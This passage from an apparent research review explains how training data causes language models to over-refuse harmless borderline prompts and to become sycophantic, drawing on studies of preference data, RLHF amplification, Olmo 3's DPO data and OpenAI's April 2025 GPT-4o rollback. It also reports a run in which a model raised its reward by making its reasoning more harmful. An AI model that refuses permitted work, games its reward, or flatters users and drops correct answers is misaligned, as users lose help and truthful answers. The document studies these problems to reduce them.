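Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for training the model to refuse the borderline prompt or to answer it. The dot products measure how much two gradients point the same way. If $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ points more toward $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than toward $g_{\text{help}}$, training on the harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse the borderline prompt, even if every label in the dataset is correct.

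Chen and colleagues tested a condition that guarantees such a push for a small enough step, and it held for 70% to 84% of borderline prompts across three models. The predicted changes correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37). This mechanism is probably one of several causes of over-refusal.

Their method leaves the updates from harmful examples unchanged, but removes the part of the borderline examples' updates that lies along the main directions of the harmful ones. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. With the same 500 examples, ordinary SFT raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with difficult OR-Bench prompts from 26% to 66%, and the new method raised it to 77%. For Gemma 7B, ordinary SFT lowered compliance from 62% to 58%, while the new method raised it to 70%. Safety on harmful prompts was the same as or better than with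 ordinary SFT. The researchers did not vary the proportions of the mixture, so the new method reduced over-refusal by changing how the model learned from it.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also kept the mixture fixed. They used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in reinforcement learning. 10% of the harmless prompts, or about 5% of the total, were borderline prompts from OR-Bench. They included harmless prompts to stop the model from refusing everything, following *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which trained models to reason about a request before answering.

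On harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar's version rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. They hoped that working through a dangerous reading of a request would help the model tell whether the request was really dangerous. They combined safety under attack and compliance with borderline prompts into a score from 0 to 1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.930 when each reward applied only to its own part of the response, 0.910 when both applied to the whole response, and 0.892 when only the safety of the answer counted.

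These differences are small, and the score is a quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which favors uneven results. A model that refused everything would be perfectly safe and still score 0.71.

One of their failed attempts shows how the effective balance can shift during training. When both rewards applied to the whole response, the answers soon stopped getting safer, but the model kept increasing its reward by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful, even though half the prompts were still harmless.

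## Why preference data can reward agreement with the user

A surplus of good refusals in safety data can teach a model to refuse too often. Similarly, if annotators of helpfulness data tend to choose responses that agree with the user, the model may learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

### False claims, opinions and flattery

Sycophancy covers several behaviors, and studies often measure only one of them. One is agreeing with a false claim, such as a wrong answer to a math problem. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts this as sycophantic when the model would otherwise have given a different answer, and calls agreement with a correct claim "genuine agreement."

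Opinions have no correct answer to check against, so researchers look for responses that change with the user's view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2 to comment on an argument about why the sun looks white from space. The model praised the reasoning when the user claimed to like the argument, but objected that the argument rested on a flawed premise when the user claimed to dislike it.

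Flattery is exaggerated praise, and it can accompany a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise is of the outcome. The model overstates how good the user's work is, without necessarily changing its position.

### Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know which qualities of a response made Anthropic's crowdworkers prefer it. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness subset and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful they were, how authoritative they were, and how well they agreed with the user's stated or implied beliefs, biases and preferences.

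They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the annotator's choice from the features:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $1$ if response A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more, and $0$ if they are similar. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the feature's effect with the other features held equal. The Bayesian regression assumed at the start that each effect was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

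This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though whether it ranked first depended on the details of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

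The feature for matching the user's views doesn't record whether those views were correct. Including truthfulness in the regression helps account for correctness, but only as far as GPT-4 could judge what was true. The analysis is also correlational, so annotators may have been responding to something else that responses agreeing with the user have in common.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic responses that endorsed them with responses that corrected them. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a short correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions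 got harder.

These falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic responses to each misconception and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. The test therefore shows how the preference model and the crowdworkers handle convincing wrong answers, which may be rare in ordinary data.

### How optimization can amplify a small preference

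*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training could enlarge a 6-point effect that seems too small to make a model noticeably sycophantic.

They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the user's position in prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. A model's sycophancy is its average rate of agreement on prompts with a false position:

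$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{false}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Flattery doesn't count, nor does agreement on a question with no right answer.

The argument starts from the formula for the best possible model, $\pi^*$, which multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim at rate $a$. Let $M_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing responses, and $M_0$ the average over its correcting ones. After optimization, the rate of agreement is

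$$a^* = \frac{a\,M_1}{a\,M_1 + (1-a)\,M_0}$$

and the change is

$$a^* - a = \frac{a(1-a)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{a\,M_1 + (1-a)\,M_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. The factor $a(1-a)$ is close to zero when the reference model almost never agrees with the claim, so optimization has little effect on agreement for those questions.

When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), $\exp(r/\beta)$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, so sycophancy increases if responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that correct the user.

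The next step connects the reward to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can separate the average scores of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarize these comparisons by the average log-odds that agreement wins:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' preferences exactly, responses that agree with the user get a higher average reward if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. Together with the previous step, this means weak optimization increases sycophancy when the comparisons are biased toward agreement.

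Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, all agreeing responses are as good as each other, and all corrections are as good as each other. The results then depend on how often annotators prefer agreement.

| Annotators prefer agreement | Agreement after optimization, $\beta = 1$ | Agreement after optimization, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
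| 52% | 32% | 49% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |

A 55% preference is within the range of effects that Sharma and colleagues found for single features. With $\beta = 0.1$, this preference is enough to turn occasional agreement into the usual response. This is the same amplification as in the borderline-prompt example, and real training would again not reach these values.

Annotators' preferences may not carry through to the model's behavior, for several reasons. One is that the win rate alone doesn't determine the sign of $B(x)$. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% do so only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but $B(x)$ is about $-0.09$ because the heavy losses in the smaller group outweigh the narrow wins in the larger one.

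Stronger optimization can also change whether agreement rises or falls. In a version of one of their counterexamples, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent explanations, have a reward of 3. If the reference model agrees half the time, the optimal rate of agreement is 55% at $\beta = 2$ but 15% at $\beta = 0.5$, because stronger optimization puts more weight on the excellent explanations. It could equally put more weight on a few very persuasive falsehoods, like those in the misconception test.

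A reward model that doesn't fit the preferences exactly weakens the guarantee further. If all probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's average error is 2 percentage points, the proof requires $B(x)$ to exceed 0.22. That corresponds to a uniform preference for agreement of about 55.5%, so the guarantee barely covers effects of the size that Sharma and colleagues measured. Amplification can still happen below this threshold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

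It is less certain why annotators would prefer agreement. They may find a supportive response more pleasant, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

### Testing the reward gap

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests whether three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favor agreement with the user. In the test prompts, the user asks a factual question and either adds a mistaken guess or challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with the reward models.

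Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, with a similar rate for all three reward models. Correcting responses had the higher average score on the rest, so these reward models don't always reward agreement.

The gap predicted the effect of optimization. The researchers sampled N responses from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. Increasing N made the selected response more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

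Some of the gap in the first measurement may reflect style, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Responses written under instructions to be supportive may also be warmer or more confident, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. In addition, one of their sample prompts asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, which doesn't involve a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results with best-of-N sampling. Selecting responses with the Claude 2 preference model reduced some forms of sycophancy, but left more sycophancy than using the same model with an added request for truthful answers.

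### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \beta\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)$$

They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model, this penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF solution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the numerical case with a 55% preference, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.20, which exactly cancels the score advantage of agreement, so the rate of agreement stays at 30%. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce what the reference model already had.

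Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. Both versions require a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false claims. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by accepting the user's framing without comment. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

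### Checking whether the user was right

The argument depends on annotators preferring agreement when it is wrong, which an overall preference for agreement doesn't establish. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three datasets. Crowdworkers made the choices in Anthropic's dataset, users of a public website voted in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries chose among four responses in Community Alignment.

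They used a language model to find the claims in each user's messages and assign them labels such as valid, invalid or contested. The model also graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative. The last column is calculated from their results and covers only pairs in which exactly one response agreed with, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correcting.

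| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Wrongly agreeing response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 50% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak, which is evidence against the simple explanation that annotators like to see users flattered.

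The last column covers pairs in which exactly one response wrongly agrees with the user. In two of the datasets, annotators chose that response more often than not. These pairs make up only 13% to 20% of the data, so they barely affect the overall margin, but they are the comparisons that matter most for the amplification argument. Pooled percentages can't replace $B(x)$, which requires preference probabilities for each prompt, and they don't control for the other qualities of the responses. Still, they give the premise some support in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and none in Community Alignment.

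The margins also varied with the kind of claim.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

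In Anthropic's data, the margins are large for valid claims, where agreement is appropriate, and about as large for contested moral or interpersonal claims. The margin is much smaller for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, however, the margin for these invalid claims is the largest the researchers report for any category. Even Community Alignment doesn't consistently penalize wrong agreement. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 pairs.

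Annotators also preferred agreement more strongly when users seemed unwilling to hear criticism. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing with the user rose from low to high, the margin in favor of agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data.

These finer results depend on a language model's judgments. That model matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items, but it flagged 42% of responses for inappropriate agreement, while two other language models flagged 31% and 32% of the same responses. The overall margin was positive in every dataset with all three models, but the small differences between categories are less certain.

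### What this means for combining datasets

A developer who adds Chatbot Arena data to Community Alignment changes the reward for agreement by different amounts on different topics. For valid factual claims, both datasets favor agreement, so the share changes only how strongly. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they point in opposite directions. If $q$ is the share of such comparisons that comes from Chatbot Arena, the combined margin is

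$$23.4\,q - 2.3\,(1-q)$$

which becomes positive once $q$ passes about 9%. The exact threshold means little, since $-2.3$ may not differ reliably from zero, but a small amount of Chatbot Arena data could evidently decide the matter. The overall mixture proportion doesn't give $q$ directly, because the datasets contain different amounts of each kind of claim. About 30% of the Community Alignment examples involve moral or interpersonal claims, compared with 18% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in Anthropic's data.

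How a developer counts comparisons also changes the mixture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into three pairs, which raised the dataset's share of the combined data from 26% of the graded examples to 52% of the pairs. The overall margin is +5.5 points with the pairs counted equally, but would have been about +7.6 if each original choice had counted once.

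Pairs in which agreement is right can also cause sycophancy. A reward model can usually recognize a red-team prompt from its wording, but recognizing a false claim requires factual knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators prefer agreement 70% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones learns the average, $0.4 + 0.3v$, where $v$ is the share of comparisons with true claims. Once $v$ exceeds one third, it scores agreement higher even on false claims, where annotators preferred correction 60% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern, that a dataset with many valid claims could teach a general association between agreement and reward.

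They recommend dividing preference data by the validity of the claim, its subject and the user's openness to criticism, then reweighting the parts where annotators reward agreement with incorrect claims. They did not train any models on the relabeled data, so whether this reduces sycophancy is still an open question.

Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because the grading instructions can also reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for supportiveness, the rubric favored responses that "validate" the user's views and penalized those that challenged the user, although the request didn't mention sycophancy.

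### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the resulting behavior. An update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought that user ratings had probably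 amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable responses. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This changed the weight on reward signals rather than the share of preference pairs. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false claim 0.1 points below a correction, while the user-rating signal scores it 0.3 points above. If the user ratings have weight $\omega$ and the main signal has weight $1-\omega$, the combined reward is higher for agreement once $\omega$ passes 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that agrees 30% of the time, the optimal rate of agreement is 14% with no weight on user ratings and 26% at $\omega = 0.2$. A new version can therefore be clearly more sycophantic than the last even though the combined reward is still higher for correction.

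These figures are only an illustration, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor a test that changed only the weight on user ratings. We can't tell from this case how much of the problem came from the ratings, from memory or from the other changes. The case fits the conjecture about people who rate responses to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up.

The behavior also went beyond agreeing with false claims. OpenAI described a model that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Much of this falls outside Shapira and colleagues' definition, so a penalty on false agreement alone would probably not have covered it.

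The company's checks before release also missed the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which response users prefer. If those measures favor agreement, a more sycophantic model will tend to do well on them.

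## How the makeup of preference data changes sycophancy

Annotators who favor agreement are one source of sycophancy in preference data, but a dataset made without annotators can also make a model more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the effect can depend on which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses, even when the responses look neutral.

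The study used Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. After pretraining, the model goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO data has about 260,000 preference pairs.

| Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | Written by Qwen3 32B | Written by Qwen3 0.6B |
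| GPT-judged | 125,000 | Picked as better by GPT-4.1, from a pool of 23 open models | Picked as worse by GPT-4.1, from the same pool |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | Written by a stronger model | Written by a weaker model |

According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the multi-turn pairs also use delta learning, with either the same two Qwen3 models or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Delta learning therefore accounts for about 52% of the data. The developers knew that it could teach unintended lessons. Larger models write longer responses, for example, so the developers limited the length difference within each pair to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

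### Abandoning a correct answer

Blank and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then objected to its answer. They used 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." None of these suggested a different answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one. The 1,000 questions were fairly easy, since every model in the study had answered all of them correctly at first.

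| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta learning pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |

The rate at which objections changed the model's answer more than doubled in the DPO stage and then stayed nearly the same. It rose for ten of the eleven objections. For the DPO model, it ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the objection.

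Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase seen with the full mixture, while training on the delta learning pairs alone produced a larger increase than the full mixture. The sycophancy rate was 21% with no delta learning data, 32% when it made up about half of the mixture, and 38% when it made up all of it. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 35%, but its full results table gives 38.1%.) These rates are only a rough guide to the effect of the proportion, because the middle run had twice as many pairs as the other two and Blank and colleagues did not vary the share while keeping the total fixed.

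Reversing the labels left every prompt and response the same, but the model almost stopped giving way. This is strong evidence that the contrast between the two responses matters, not just the text the model sees. Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, because it taught the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. Measured accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, although part of the drop came from wordy answers that exceeded the test's length limit.

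When the researchers used SFT on the chosen responses alone, the rate rose only to 21.3%. Six other methods that, like DPO, contrast good and bad responses gave rates from 32% to 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. Two of the three highest rates came from models that often failed to give a readable answer.

### Predicting the effect from the writers

Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen model and the rejected model would write response $y$ to a given prompt. If someone shuffles two responses, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

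$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. Delta learning therefore rewards anything the chosen model does more often than the rejected model does, whether or not it makes the response better.

Blank and colleagues applied this to sycophancy. If the chosen model abandons correct answers at rate $s_C$ and the rejected model at rate $s_R$, the reward for giving way should be roughly

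$$\log\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time when a user disputed a correct answer, and Qwen3 0.6B gave in 0.6% of the time, for a log-ratio of about 3.1. This step is a bold approximation because it assumes that the student model learns this difference between its teachers, even though the training data contains almost no such conversations.

To test the predictor, the researchers trained 15 student models on the same prompts, using responses from different pairs of teachers. They chose the teachers from nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models and always paired models from the same family. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The table shows some of the results, with log-ratios calculated from the published rates.

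| Chosen model / rejected model | $s_C$ | $s_R$ | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B / Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B / Olmo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B / Olmo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B / Qwen3 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
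| Qwen3 14B / Qwen3 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |

The chosen model's own sycophancy rate is a poor predictor of its student's. Llama 3.1 8B gave in more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, but its student was less sycophantic. A student can also be more sycophantic than either of its teachers, as with the Qwen3 pair in the first row.

The larger teacher was often the more sycophantic one, so size could explain part of the correlation. For Olmo 2, the smaller teacher was more sycophantic, and the student was more sycophantic when that teacher wrote the chosen responses, as the log-ratio predicts. But Qwen3 14B and 4B were almost equally sycophantic, and the student's rate was 24.5% when the 14B model wrote the chosen responses and 6.6% when the 4B model did. Something about the larger model's responses evidently matters besides its sycophancy on this test. The log-ratio still has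 some predictive value among only the pairs in which the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses, where the published rates give an $R^2$ of about 0.58.

For the GPT-judged pairs, Blank and colleagues averaged the sycophancy rates of the models in the pool, weighting each model by how many chosen or rejected responses it had written. The student trained on these pairs also fit the pattern.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a reason why a single pair of teachers should have a stronger effect than a pool. Suppose a trait such as bullet points appears in a fraction $t_C$ of the chosen model's responses and $t_R$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looked only at this trait, and guessed when it didn't distinguish the responses, could identify the chosen one with accuracy

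$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|t_C - t_R\big|$$

With rates of 60% and 20%, this is 70%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. In a pool, a model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its habits partly cancel out. Traits that better models tend to share don't cancel out, because a judge who picks the better response will also tend to pick the one with the trait. If stronger models give in to users more often, this could explain why the GPT-judged pairs raised sycophancy too. Curci and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so the link is a conjecture.

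### The same test on Tulu 3

Tulu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1, went through the same three stages, but its developers used GPT to compare responses from a pool of models for all the DPO pairs. Its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% in the DPO stage.

Blank and colleagues then went back to the SFT version. They kept the prompts from Tulu 3's DPO data, but used Qwen3 32B to generate all the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B to generate all the rejected ones. The rate after DPO was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% when they used Olmo 3's DPO data instead. The 7.0% and 27.0% runs used the same starting model, prompts and general method, so most of the difference probably comes from where the responses came from and how they were labeled. This is the best evidence that whether DPO raises sycophancy depends on the data.

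### Why filtering failed

Olmo 3's preference data seems to contain few examples that would teach the model to give way to users. Only about 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and a search for users correcting the model on a fact found 11 cases. In these, the user typically asked for an update to something the model had missed, and both responses complied.

The researchers also had a language model judge how far each response endorsed the user's position. Agreement was rare, at 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses. When exactly one response endorsed a false claim, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true claims. By this measure, the data doesn't have the bias toward false agreement that Shapira and colleagues' amplification argument requires.

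Next, the team tried to find the responsible pairs using the model's internal activations. They measured how the activations had changed between SFT and DPO on the test questions, and looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in a similar direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs identified by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

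Another method scored pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring delta learning pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. The method did work on an older preference dataset. It most likely failed here because each delta learning pair contributes only a little to the effect.

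Training on random samples of the delta learning pairs supports this.

| Delta learning pairs used | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT only) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

About 75,000 pairs are enough to match the official DPO model's sycophancy rate of 31.6%, and the rate keeps rising with more pairs. Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the DPO data without changing the model's sycophancy, but this would hold only if the remaining pairs all came from the delta learning subset. More pairs also meant more training steps, so the curve doesn't show how much of the rise is due to more data and how much to longer training.

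The curve also makes the failed filtering less surprising. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been delta learning pairs, 65,000 would have remained, enough for a rate of nearly 30%. Filtering could have worked only if the removed pairs had mattered much more than the rest.

### Evidence for an earlier origin

By contrast, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM 3 3B after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT.

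They used three tests. In the first, the model is given a rebuttal to its correct answer on a math or medical question, and the score is how often it switches to a wrong one. In the second, users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model which of two opinions it supports. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The third measures whether the model, when asked for personal advice, validates the user, avoids direct guidance, and accepts the user's framing of the situation.

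| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| Rebuttals | Tulu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Rebuttals | SmolLM 3 | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
| Opinions | Tulu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| Opinions | SmolLM 3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
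| Advice | Tulu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |
| Advice | SmolLM 3 | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, which is consistent with Blank and colleagues' account of its data. SmolLM 3 may not be a counterexample, even though part of its preference data also came from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Those pairs are in the part of the data that teaches the model to reason before answering, and Yang and colleagues tested it with reasoning switched off.

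The largest later increase came after DPO, when reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's score on opinions by another 11.7 points. In Blank and colleagues' test, however, the same stage had hardly changed how often the model gave way.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The advice test includes posts by people an online community judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised the share of Olmo 3's responses that validated these people's feelings from 74% to 88%, but lowered the share that accepted their framing from 88% to 71%. The overall advice score in the table includes the validation measure but not the framing measure.

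Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers about opinions, then scored samples of the training data along that direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, and Olmo 3's preference data scored somewhat higher than its SFT data. But SFT used about 17 times as many examples as preference training for Olmo 3 and 7 times as many for Tulu 3, so the researchers conclude that models are probably exposed to more sycophancy during SFT.

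This part of the argument is weaker than the stage comparison. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of grade-school math problems about invented people, which suggests the direction also picks up features that have little to do with sycophancy. Pushing Olmo 3's activations along it made the model's answers only slightly more sycophantic. The scores also don't predict the effect of DPO. Chosen responses outscored rejected ones by nearly the same amount in Olmo 3's data and Tulu 3's, but only Olmo 3 became more likely to give way.

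Counting examples is a poor measure of exposure for contrastive training in any case, as the experiment with reversed labels shows.

### Two tests of the same checkpoints

The two teams' results disagree mostly because they worded the objection differently. The models can't be the cause, because both teams tested the same SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3.

Every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' test includes a specific wrong answer, often with an invented explanation or citation. Half of the rebuttals come before the question, as a note about what the answer is, so the model hasn't yet given an answer. The 11 objections in Blank and colleagues' main test only express doubt or state that the answer is wrong, but their appendix reports results for six more that name a wrong answer.

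| Test | Olmo 3 after SFT | Olmo 3 after DPO | Tulu 3 after SFT | Tulu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, wrong answer named | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Both teams found that DPO barely changed how often Olmo 3 gave in when the user named a wrong answer. In Blank and colleagues' version of the test, the rate could hardly have risen, because the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' rates started lower, but they found only a small overall increase, which came entirely from the math questions. On the medical questions, the rate fell from 87% to 82%.

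In all three rows, DPO did not make Tulu 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer. The agreement is reassuring because the teams used different questions, objections and grading methods.

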